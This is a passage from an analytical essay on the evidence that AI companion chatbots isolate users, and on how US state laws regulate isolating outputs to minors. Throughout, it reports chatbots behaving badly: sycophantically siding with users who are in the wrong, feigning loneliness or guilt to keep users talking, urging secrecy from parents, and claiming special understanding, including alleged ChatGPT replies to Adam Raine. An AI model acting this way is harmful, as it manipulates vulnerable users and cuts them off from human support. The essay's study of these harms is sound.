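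Suppose one participant's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She starts talking to ChatGPT for forty minutes a night, and at the end of the month she is lonely. Another participant has a good month, talks to it for only five minutes a day, and is not lonely. Across many such people, heavy use would be correlated with loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. But the first participant's nightly conversations may also have kept her from calling her friends. The trial can't distinguish these explanations.

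Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start accounts for the possibility that lonely people were heavier users from the beginning. It doesn't account for the breakup, because the participant who had it was no lonelier than anyone else when the trial began.

People who spoke with a chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. The same problem makes that change hard to interpret, because researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People who choose to speak to a chatbot for an hour may differ from people who choose to type for an hour.

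OpenAI acknowledges that extended use is only correlated with worse outcomes and that the trial's design can't establish the cause. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by limiting half the participants to five minutes a day and asking the others to talk for half an hour. This matters for laws such as California's SB 1119, which limits minors' time with chatbots, because a limit would reduce teenagers' loneliness only if heavy use contributes to it.

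*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the trial, avoids this problem by comparing participants according to the type of conversation they were assigned. It examined whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the month and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the figures were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics.

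This is the trial's most direct evidence of displacement, because a month with an ordinary assistant shifted people's preferences away from other humans, even though no one had instructed it to be a companion. But participants only said whom they would prefer to talk to. Someone may become more open to confiding in a chatbot and still call her sister as often as before.

### Flattery and quarrels

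The trials above varied how a chatbot sounded or what people discussed with it. Experiments on sycophancy are closer to the content the laws address, because they vary how the chatbot responds when someone complains about another person.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often language models flatter users. The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

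The researchers then ran two experiments on people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and read a reply that either supported their behaviour or told them they were at fault. In the other, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was randomly set to be sycophantic or not.

Participants who got sycophantic replies were less willing than other participants to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. The real conflicts are the better guide to what happens outside an experiment, and the difference there was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who got sycophantic replies were also surer that they had been right, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

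One likely reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A reply can therefore push two people apart without criticizing either of them.

The experiments compared a chatbot that flattered people with one that did not, so some of the difference may come from the latter persuading people to make amends. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do, and many people apologise after first deciding not to.

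Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because it gave better advice.

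This trial gives the strongest reason of any to worry about isolation. If a friend's disagreement starts to feel tiresome compared with a chatbot's constant approval, people may eventually spend less time with the friend. But people can become less satisfied with their friends without seeing them less, and three weeks is a short time in which to observe friendships ending.

### How relief and isolation can go together

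AI companions that relieve loneliness could still isolate people, because loneliness can change within minutes while friendships usually take months to fade. Even so, people in this debate often treat evidence of that relief as a reason to doubt that companions isolate anyone.

Suppose a woman scores 30 out of 60 on the UCLA loneliness scale most evenings. Talking to her AI companion lowers her score to 25, but it returns to 30 by the next evening. Before she had the companion, feeling lonely sometimes made her ring a friend. Now the conversations ease the feeling, so she rings less often, and after a year two of her friendships have lapsed. By then she might score 35 on a normal evening and 30 after a conversation. Each conversation would still make her less lonely, but she would be more isolated than a year earlier.

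The evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness is stronger than the evidence that they reduce contact with other people. De Freitas's experiments support the idea that users get the same temporary relief each day. Evidence of lost contact comes mostly from studies without random assignment, such as *Living with AI Companions*, in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that more engaged Character.AI users spent less time with people in person. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a literature review, reports that displacement of human contact has been documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the population.

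The story about the woman also depends on relief weakening the urge to contact people. The Replika trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its chatbot users wanted company more than the word-game players did, at least for the first two weeks.

De Freitas suggests another way companions could replace people. When a companion claims to be hurt or lonely, users may start to give it care that might otherwise have gone to a friend or a parent. If so, a companion that constantly asked for reassurance could isolate its user even if it gave her little comfort. This is only a prediction so far, and De Freitas proposes testing whether people who feel responsible for their companion withdraw more from others.

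### No trial has tested isolating messages

None of these trials tested the isolating output that the duty forbids. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer, but did not make it criticise the user's friends or ask the user to keep secrets. De Freitas's farewell experiments used clingy messages, but measured only how long people stayed in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues came closest, since a reply that tells someone she was right in a quarrel may also justify avoiding the other person. But the chatbot in their experiments was not required to suggest that she stay away.

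Replika and ChatGPT may have sent isolating messages to some participants in the longer trials. Guingrich and Graziano collected conversations from participants who agreed to share them, so a researcher could look for such messages and check whether the people who received them became lonelier. A correlation would not prove that the messages caused the loneliness, because someone who is already falling out with her friends complains about them more, which gives the chatbot more chances to take her side.

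The reassuring averages also don't show that isolating messages are harmless. The interval that Kirk and colleagues reported for social health extends down to −0.02 standard deviations. An average loss of that size could mean that one person in fifty got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. A trial can therefore find almost no average effect even if a chatbot seriously harms a few people, which is the kind of harm the lawsuits concern.

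Directly testing messages that encourage isolation would be hard to justify. No ethics board should let researchers assign a lonely fifteen-year-old to a chatbot that tells her not to trust her mother. Researchers could show adults a single isolating reply to an imagined conflict, much as Cheng and colleagues did with flattery, but that would reveal little about the effect of getting such replies every night.

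A safer experiment would remove the messages instead of adding them. An operator could give a random half of its users a version trained to avoid isolating output, leave the others with the current version, and ask both groups over the following six months how often they saw friends and family. If the messages are rare, the experiment would need many participants. Suppose 2% of users receive them and avoiding them improves those users' social contact by 0.3 standard deviations. The average difference between the groups would then be only 0.006 standard deviations, and detecting it reliably would take more than 400,000 people in each group. University researchers could hardly recruit that many, but the largest operators have millions of users and could run the experiment as part of an ordinary update.

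## What happens to long-term and teenage users?

Researchers who can't experiment on an operator's users can survey people about their chatbots and their friends, then survey them again months later. These surveys cover up to a year, much longer than the trials, and include people who chose to use a chatbot. But because researchers don't randomly assign who uses a chatbot, users may differ from other people in ways the chatbot didn't cause.

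The surveys give fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots for company. There is weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier or reduce the time they spend with others, and nearly all of it comes from adults.

### Three explanations for the same correlation

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a companion chatbot every day see their friends less than other people do. The chatbot may have taken up time they would have spent with friends (displacement). Or people who already saw little of their friends may have been more likely to start using a chatbot (selection). More hopefully, lonely people may be using chatbots to practise talking, and may have answered the survey before the practice had helped.

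A single survey can't distinguish these explanations because it measures everything at one point in time. A study that follows people over time is more likely to distinguish them, since each explanation predicts a different sequence of events.

| Explanation | Expected order of events | Expected result among people who were equally lonely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Chatbot use rises, then contact with people falls | Heavier users later see people less |
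| Selection | Loneliness rises or contact falls, then chatbot use rises | Heavier and lighter users later do equally well |
| Practice | Chatbot use rises, then contact with people rises | Heavier users later see people more |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. A man might start talking to a chatbot because he is lonely, then turn down an invitation because he would rather stay in and talk to it.

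### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

The best evidence on whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first is from Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants were 40 years old on average and that 979 of them completed all four surveys. Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions, and between 26% and 30% had done so at all.

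Participants also reported how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people. Those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, as selection predicts. But people whose chatbot use increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. These results suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them somewhat lonelier.

The evidence for the first half of the loop is stronger. Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a stable self-image, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change. That is plausible, but the harmful effect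 appeared only on a single-question measure, in an analysis the researchers call exploratory, so it could also be a chance result.

Folk and Dunn also asked about events that could cause both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a move or a breakup. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore less likely to explain the results, though someone might rely on a chatbot for a few weeks afterward and then stop.

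Emotional isolation, as the researchers use the term, is a feeling, so it is closer to loneliness than to social isolation as defined here. They did not measure how often anyone saw other people.

### Time spent with other people

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, participants estimated how long they had spent with other people in person each day over the past week, on a six-point scale from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. They rated their well-being in both surveys.

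The researchers wanted to know whether people who were more engaged with chatbots had lower well-being because they spent less time with others. To test this, they split the relationship into two steps. Let *X* be a person's engagement with chatbots, *H* their time with people and *W* their well-being, all at the second survey. Leaving out the control variables, the equations are

*H* = *dX*

*W* = *bH* + *cX*.

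The part of the relationship accounted for by time with people is *d* × *b*, and *c* is the rest. The second equation also controls for people's well-being and engagement a year earlier.

For interaction intensity, which combines daily use with how attached a person feels to chatbots, *d* was −0.17 and *b* was 0.14. Multiplying them gives about −0.02. So if one user's intensity was a standard deviation higher than another's, the model would predict that her well-being was very slightly lower, by about 0.02 standard deviations, because she spent less time with people.

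Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time in person "mainly explained" the link between engagement and well-being, but their own estimates don't support this. The remaining link, *c*, was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part explained by time with people. It narrowly missed statistical significance, but that doesn't show it is zero. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that time with people accounts for about 30% of the link.

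The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers did not ask about time with people in the first survey. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people, talk to her chatbot more and become less happy because of the move. Her answers would then fit displacement even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

Another problem is that three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and social support. People who spend more time with others will tend to score higher on those questions, so the test partly compares two measures of social life.

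Most participants did not return for the second survey, mainly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier chatbot users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the people who did not return.

Even so, the study gives some idea of how much selection matters. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a DeepLearning.AI article about an earlier survey of companion users, reports a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and using chatbots mainly for companionship. In the year-long study, the figure for companionship use was −0.06 after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being. The measures differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but such a large drop suggests that most of the gap in well-being already existed when the year-long study began.

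Selection may not have caused all of that earlier gap. Half the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year before the first survey. If using it had already led them to lose friends, their well-being would have been low when the study began, and adjusting for their initial well-being would have hidden the harm.

### Before and after joining a Replika forum

A study that observes people before they use a companion would avoid this problem. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted one with Reddit posts. They identified people who wrote about "my Replika" and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared 1,984 of these people with similar Reddit users who posted about chatbots like ChatGPT, about voice assistants or about neither.

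The researchers matched the groups on their earlier behaviour, including how often they posted and how often they expressed loneliness or distress. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect as

(change among Replika users) − (change among the comparison group).

If everyone on Reddit became gloomier that year, the subtraction would remove the shared change.

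According to automated classifiers, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose 0.6 to 1.4 points more. The paper also reports that Replika users expressed loneliness 63% to 106% more than the comparison groups. This sounds far more alarming than the percentage-point increase, presumably because such posts are rare.

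These results are weaker evidence of harm than they look, because a person's first post in a Replika forum divides "before" from "after", and that person may have used Replika for months by then. Someone might join the forum because an update has changed their companion and upset them. Joining also changes what people write about. The researchers seem to have counted posts in the Replika forums themselves, where loneliness is a common topic and where, by definition, nobody had posted in the year before. Part of the increase could therefore come from people describing loneliness they had felt all along.

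Replika users showed little sign of withdrawing from other people on Reddit. They replied to others relatively less than people in the ChatGPT and voice assistant groups did, but how much they replied did not change significantly compared with ordinary Reddit users.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 adults who used companion chatbots. Some described gaining social confidence, and others withdrawing from people. One man whose girlfriend had died picked a celebrity character who reminded him of her and told it everything. His loss came before he used the chatbot, as selection predicts, but we can't tell from the interview whether the character helped him return to other people or kept him from them.

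### How people become attached

Many people come to use chatbots as companions without setting out to. Among participants in the year-long study who were still using chatbots at the end, the share who described them as some kind of companion rose from 52% to 66%. People who used Character.AI intensively at the first survey were more likely to use it for companionship later, whatever their original reason. Shi and colleagues argue that this also happens with general assistants. For example, someone who asks for help with a tense email to a colleague may end up talking about how the colleague makes her feel.

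Hwang, Li and colleagues observed the early stages of this process in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). They recruited 110 adults who already used Replika or Character.ai and had them talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. They gave the chatbot no name or personality and instructed it to do little more than listen, respond and keep its answers short, though it could draw on earlier conversations.

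In the first week, participants rated the plain chatbot much like their own companion on most measures, but in the second week they rated it clearly lower on most of them. The gap narrowed from the third week. By the end, their attachment to the two did not differ significantly, although they still considered their own companion harder to replace. The gap may have narrowed partly because 26 people dropped out, and those who stayed may have liked the plain chatbot more.

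How participants felt about their own companion also predicted how they felt about the new chatbot. People may therefore carry a habit of attachment from one product to another. If so, a teenager who loses access to a companion app might become attached to a homework assistant instead. But the researchers did not ask whether people who became attached saw less of their friends.

OpenAI has much more data on such conversations than outside researchers do. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how the company used automated classifiers to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional states in about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users over three months. OpenAI also surveyed about 4,000 users. But conversation logs don't show whether a user spent time with family or friends afterwards.

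Shi and colleagues write that emotional conversations make up about 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Claude, according to company reports, and that about a quarter of American users say they have turned to AI for emotional support. Most of these people probably do so only occasionally.

### Close bonds and loneliness

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially, and sorted them into five profiles by how they related to the AI. The most attached group averaged 2.6 on a seven-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.1 for the group that treated the AI most like a tool. This is the opposite of what we would expect if close relationships with chatbots isolated people.

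This result is only weakly reassuring, because the most attached group was just 6.5% of the sample, or about 30 people, and the profiles explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The survey also measured people only once, so it can't show whether a close bond with a chatbot relieved their loneliness or whether people who bond easily with chatbots also bond easily with other people. It is still evidence against the idea that anyone who loves a chatbot must be lonely.

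Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and likewise found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

### Which explanation fits best

The best-supported explanation is selection, meaning that lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures that loneliness came before chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller link between companionship and well-being once they accounted for how people were doing earlier.

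Chatbot use probably displaces some time with other people too, but the average effect on adults seems to be small. Folk and Dunn found evidence in only one of their measures that chatbot use made people lonelier. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with people, but did not establish which came first. Chatbot use could still seriously harm a few users even if the average effect is small.

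The idea that companion chatbots give people practice for talking to others has the least support as an account of ordinary use, since none of the studies that followed people over time found that heavier users went on to see others more. Deliberate practice does seem to work. In a 2026 experiment by Dunn and others, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

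This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can increase contact with other people. A chatbot that helped the fifteen-year-old plan what to say to her mother would do much the same. But most people who talk to a companion every evening aren't preparing for anything, so they may not get this benefit.

### Teenagers

Folk and Dunn, Zhang and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Sahandi and Banks all studied adults. Some of the Reddit users may have been teenagers, but the researchers did not analyse them separately.

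The large surveys of American teenagers mostly measure how many use chatbots and what they use them for. Pew's survey, for example, couldn't show whether the 12% who had sought emotional support from a chatbot had fewer friends than others, or whether they had lost friends before or after turning to it.

Herbener and Damholdt came closer to the question in a 2025 study of how Danish high-school students' chatbot use related to their social connectedness. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies that link chatbots to problems such as greater loneliness and less social contact offline. But such a link could arise because lonely students turn to chatbots (selection) or because chatbots replace time with other people (displacement). The study's title, a question about whether lonely youngsters are turning to chatbots for companionship, suggests selection, while the laws rest on the assumption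 that chatbots cause at least some of the harm.

Lawmakers therefore have to extrapolate from adults, and the effect on teenagers could be larger or smaller. Most teenagers spend several hours a day at school with people their own age, which should limit how isolated a chatbot can make them. But teenagers are still learning how to confide in friends and make up after a quarrel. A boy who takes every quarrel to a chatbot might spend as much time with his classmates as before and still grow less close to them, which a survey that measured only hours spent with people would not detect.

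The fact that young people talk to each other less than they used to isn't enough to show that chatbots are isolating them. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94 carried devices that recorded snippets of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by 28%. That decline came before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall since then could be part of the same trend.

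The new laws could provide better evidence once they take effect in January 2027. Researchers could compare changes in teenagers' social lives in Washington, Oregon and New York with changes in states without such a law. This would be a difference-in-differences study like the one on Reddit, but with an event that no teenager chose. It would need measurements from before the laws took effect. It would also measure the combined effect of each law's provisions, so it couldn't isolate the effect of a ban on encouraging isolation.

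### Who is most at risk

Most of the laws use age as their main criterion, but the studies of adults suggest that the vulnerable users are those who have few people to talk to and go to a chatbot for emotional support. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that these users had lower well-being. This group includes plenty of adults and excludes many teenagers.

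Personality seems to matter as well. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users and found that loneliness predicted how intimate people became with their AI companion. The strength of this link depended on their age and how insecure they were in close relationships. Liu and colleagues found that neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, helped predict which users were lonely.

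These findings show which users are doing badly, but not necessarily which users chatbots harm most. An anxious woman with two friends would probably be lonelier than average even if she didn't use a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots harm her more than other people, researchers would have to compare her with an equally anxious person who has as few friends and doesn't use one. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and she considers the question urgent because well-meaning companies may offer chatbots to them.

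Heavy use alone is an unreliable warning sign. Liu and colleagues sorted users into seven groups, including "fulfilled dependent" users and lonely people who used chatbots only lightly. An operator that looked only at hours of use could intervene with contented people and overlook someone who talks to her chatbot for ten minutes a day because she has nobody else.

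## What exactly do American state laws forbid?

State chatbot laws mostly protect minors, although the users who do worst with companion chatbots tend to have few other people to talk to, and many of them are adults. The laws also differ in what they protect minors from. Washington's law names isolation from family and friends. California's doesn't use the word "isolation", but it covers several of the messages a chatbot might use to isolate a child. New York makes it unlawful to offer a chatbot that encourages a minor to self-isolate, whereas most other states only require operators to take precautions.

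### The wording of the main laws

The most explicit provision is in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version of HB 2225 that the House passed. It lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures against when they know the user is a minor. One is outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends". Another is feigned loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave, similar to some of the farewell messages that De Freitas's team recorded.

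New York's wording on isolation hardly changed as the bill went through the legislature. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, already covered encouraging users to self-isolate, keep conversations with the chatbot secret, or not seek help. The first amended version, also published by the Senate, repeats this language.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, lists fourteen kinds of conduct, at least four of which relate to isolation. CalMatters (2026) publishes the final text along with summaries of the earlier drafts.

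Colorado's HB 26-1263 requires reasonable measures against "statements that simulate emotional dependence", according to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly. Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 29 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), and the state's attorney general has since drafted rules to explain it.

| Law | Who is protected | What it targets | Standard of care | Start date |
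|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 (as the House passed it) | Users the operator knows are minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot; encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | Reasonable measures | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Encouraging users "to self-isolate", to keep their conversations secret, or not to seek help from professionals or "appropriate adults" | None stated; offering the feature is unlawful | 1 January 2027 |
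| California, SB 1119 | Under-18s, and everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Discouraging a child from taking "health or safety concerns" to a suitable adult; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging emotional reliance; encouraging the child to "conceal usage" | Reasonable measures | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Minors | Simulated emotional dependence; the draft rules add isolation from "real-world supports" | Reasonable measures | 1 January 2027 |
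| Connecticut, SB 5 | Minors | Offering a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions | Whether it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" them | 2027 |

Levy and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, both report that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it. The bill as introduced would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, on 26 April 2027.

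### One reply under four laws

The chatbot's reply to the fifteen-year-old, who had fallen out with her best friend and was thinking of telling her mother, shows how the laws differ. The next table shows whether each part of the reply is probably the kind of message each law targets.

| Part of the reply | Washington | New York | California | Colorado (August draft rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother will only take the friend's side | Probably, as encouragement to withhold information from a parent | Probably, if telling her mother counts as seeking help | Probably not, since a quarrel is not obviously a health or safety concern | Probably, as encouragement to withdraw from a parent |
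| Nobody else knows her as well | Only if "designed to" promote isolation or exclusive reliance | Probably, as a claim to a personal relationship | Yes, as a claim of special understanding | Yes, as a claim to be uniquely able to understand her |
| This can stay between the two of them | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

California's provision on confiding in adults covers only health and safety concerns, so a chatbot could talk a child out of discussing a quarrel, a bad grade or a first boyfriend with an adult without violating it. The state's secrecy provision covers encouraging a child to "conceal usage", which clearly includes hiding the app from a parent but may not include hiding what the child said to it.

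The law is a much better fit for the case it is named after. ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam Raine not to open up to his mother about his mental pain, a health concern. It also allegedly told him that it had seen everything about him while his brother had not, a claim of special understanding.

New York's secrecy provision has a different gap. It covers only secrecy about interactions with the chatbot, so it would not apply if a chatbot advised a boy not to tell his parents about a party. Washington's provision would cover that advice, since it applies to information of any kind.

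### What "designed to" means for text nobody wrote

Washington's phrase "designed to promote isolation" could mean several things, because a language model can produce a sentence like "you don't need them, you have me" without anyone at the company having wanted or even imagined it.

A court might look for a human purpose, in which case the provision would cover little more than operators that instructed their chatbots to turn users against their friends. It would not cover a chatbot that encourages isolation because its model learned from people's ratings to take the user's side, which is one of the more likely causes.

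Alternatively, a court might decide from a message's wording alone that it is designed to isolate, just as we can tell that an advertisement is designed to sell something without meeting the person who wrote it. A transcript would then be enough to prove a case. But on this reading "designed to" adds very little, and courts prefer interpretations that give every word some effect.

The most promising way to read "designed to" is to look at how the operator built and maintained the product. Colorado's attorney general has had to consider the phrase because it appears in two of the exemptions in that state's law. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft from August 2026, the department would consider whether a chatbot has a name, an avatar or a backstory, whether it remembers past conversations,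 and whether the operator's training "failed to address sycophantic behavior".

To decide whether a service is designed to encourage emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the operator tested its safeguards and promptly fixed the weaknesses it found. An operator that ignored its own test results could therefore have "designed" its chatbot for dependence, even if it never wanted users to become dependent.

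Colorado's rules don't bind courts in Washington, but the same reading makes sense there. Operators influence a chatbot's output through the training data, instructions and tests they choose, not by writing each sentence. A duty to take reasonable measures would also be an odd way to prohibit only deliberate conduct, since a company that sets out to isolate children has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

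Washington's legislators qualified some items in the list with "designed to", but not the one about encouraging minors to withhold information from parents. Courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. A state lawyer should therefore have an easier case with a transcript of a chatbot telling a girl to hide something from her mother than with one of it disparaging her friends.

Operators in Washington may have a further defence when an isolating remark involves no emotional relationship. The bill describes manipulative engagement techniques as ones that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". Suppose a boy asks an assistant for help with an essay and mentions that he is seeing his father at the weekend, and the assistant says he would be better off staying away. The remark is isolating, but the boy has no emotional relationship with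 the assistant and the remark may not start one, so the operator could argue that it isn't a manipulative engagement technique. The state could answer that isolating outputs must qualify because the legislature listed them as an example of such techniques.

### Whether agreeing counts as encouraging

"Encouraging" is the key word in New York's provision and in much of California's. It is easy to apply when the chatbot is the first to suggest avoiding someone, but in many conversations the user will raise the idea first.

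Suppose a boy writes to a chatbot, "I'm done having lunch with them. I'd rather sit in the library and talk to you." The chatbot encourages him to withdraw if it answers "Good, they don't deserve you", but not if it asks what happened at lunch. "That makes sense. I'm glad you're here" is harder to classify, because it suggests nothing new but approves of his plan and slightly rewards him for it.

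In ordinary English, we can encourage people to do things they have already decided to do. If a girl tells a friend that she is dropping out of school and the friend says "good for you", the friend has encouraged her. New York's wording supports this reading because it covers outputs that "contain encouragement", which depends on what the chatbot wrote and not on whether the user would have done the same thing anyway.

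Operators will argue for a narrower reading, in which a chatbot encourages withdrawal only if it urges the user to withdraw. They can say that a broader reading would make almost any sympathetic reply to a teenager complaining about friends unlawful. The objection has some force, since teenagers complain about their friends a lot and often need sympathy.

But the narrow meaning would leave out what may be the most common kind of isolating message. Cheng and colleagues found that language models often agree with users who are in the wrong in a conflict with someone, and that people who get such replies are less willing to repair the relationship. A chatbot that always agreed with its users could isolate some of them without suggesting that they avoid anyone.

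The provisions on flattery only partly cover encouraging isolation, because telling a boy that his friends sound unkind is not quite flattery. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery and sycophancy among the features New York prohibits, and California's list includes praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

A workable line would separate acknowledging a feeling ("That sounds lonely") from endorsing withdrawal ("you're better off without them"). Operators could train a model on this distinction, and most reviewers could apply it, though they would probably still disagree about "I'm glad you're here".

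The states also differ on how much a chatbot may encourage users to rely on it. Washington's list includes promoting "exclusive reliance" on the chatbot for emotional support, while California's covers encouraging any reliance. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You can always talk to me about this, and your mum might want to hear it too." The second half should keep the message from counting as promoting exclusive reliance in Washington, although the first half might count as prompting the user to return for support, which is also on Washington's list. In California, mentioning the user's mother makes no obvious difference, because the chatbot is still inviting the user to rely on it.

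It is sometimes right to advise a user to keep away from a relative. California's law expressly allows a chatbot to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. New York's law refers to "appropriate adults", which could exclude a violent stepfather. Washington's refers to "parents or other trusted adults", which taken literally counts every parent as trusted. A court would probably not punish an operator because its chatbot told a girl to confide in a teacher before confiding in a father who hits her, but Washington's text doesn't make this clear.

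### What "reasonable measures" excuse

Washington, California and Colorado require operators to take adequate precautions against isolating messages, so such a message does not break the law by itself. Suppose an operator runs thousands of test conversations with simulated teenagers, finds a few isolating replies, retrains the model and tests it again. If a real teenager later receives such a reply, the operator has probably still complied. But if the operator releases a new model without repeating the tests, and isolating replies become common, it would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable.

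Neither Washington's bill nor California's law defines the phrase. The fullest official explanation is in Colorado's draft rules. The legislature did not require any rules on chatbots, but the attorney general thought they would make operators' obligations clearer, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Under the August draft, the department would ask whether the operator:

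- regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors
- checked that they still worked after updates and new features
- monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found

The draft also lists behaviors the tests should look for, including encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or trusted adults, encouraging secrecy, implying that the chatbot is uniquely able to understand or care for the child, and expressing loneliness or guilt to keep the conversation going. The rules would make Colorado's duty one of the most detailed on isolation, although the legislature's summary mentions only simulated dependence.

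The draft describes the duty as preventing responses that "simulate" emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports, and that word needs fixing. A chatbot simulates dependence when it pretends to need the user, as in "Please don't leave me", but it is hard to see how a response could simulate isolation. Further down, the same rule has "stimulates" instead, which would cover responses that make the user dependent or isolated. That meaning is much wider and fits the list of tests better, since a chatbot can encourage a child to withdraw from her parents without pretending to feel anything.

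The draft provision on reasonable measures does not set a maximum rate of messages that encourage isolation. An operator that cut its rate from one reply in a thousand to one in ten thousand would have good evidence of effort but couldn't be sure it had done enough to comply.

Colorado applies a different standard to some of the other conduct it prohibits with minors, requiring operators to take "technically feasible measures". When judging these measures, the department would consider whether the operator could have substantially altered the chatbot or not released it at all. It does not list those options among the factors for dependence and isolation. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents who campaigned for a stronger law think the wording of both standards leaves too much to the technology companies.

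Businesses, by contrast, want more time to comply. The attorney general's interim draft, published on 6 October, kept the start date of 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication, or a grace period. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar objections from groups in technology, banking and other industries.

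The attorney general responded in a cover letter, promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber pointed out that this promise isn't binding and that the letter doesn't define "egregious" or "intentional". If the office keeps this promise, operators in Colorado will at first get away with more than the rules allow, because few isolating messages are intentional and a single one may not look egregious until somebody has been hurt.

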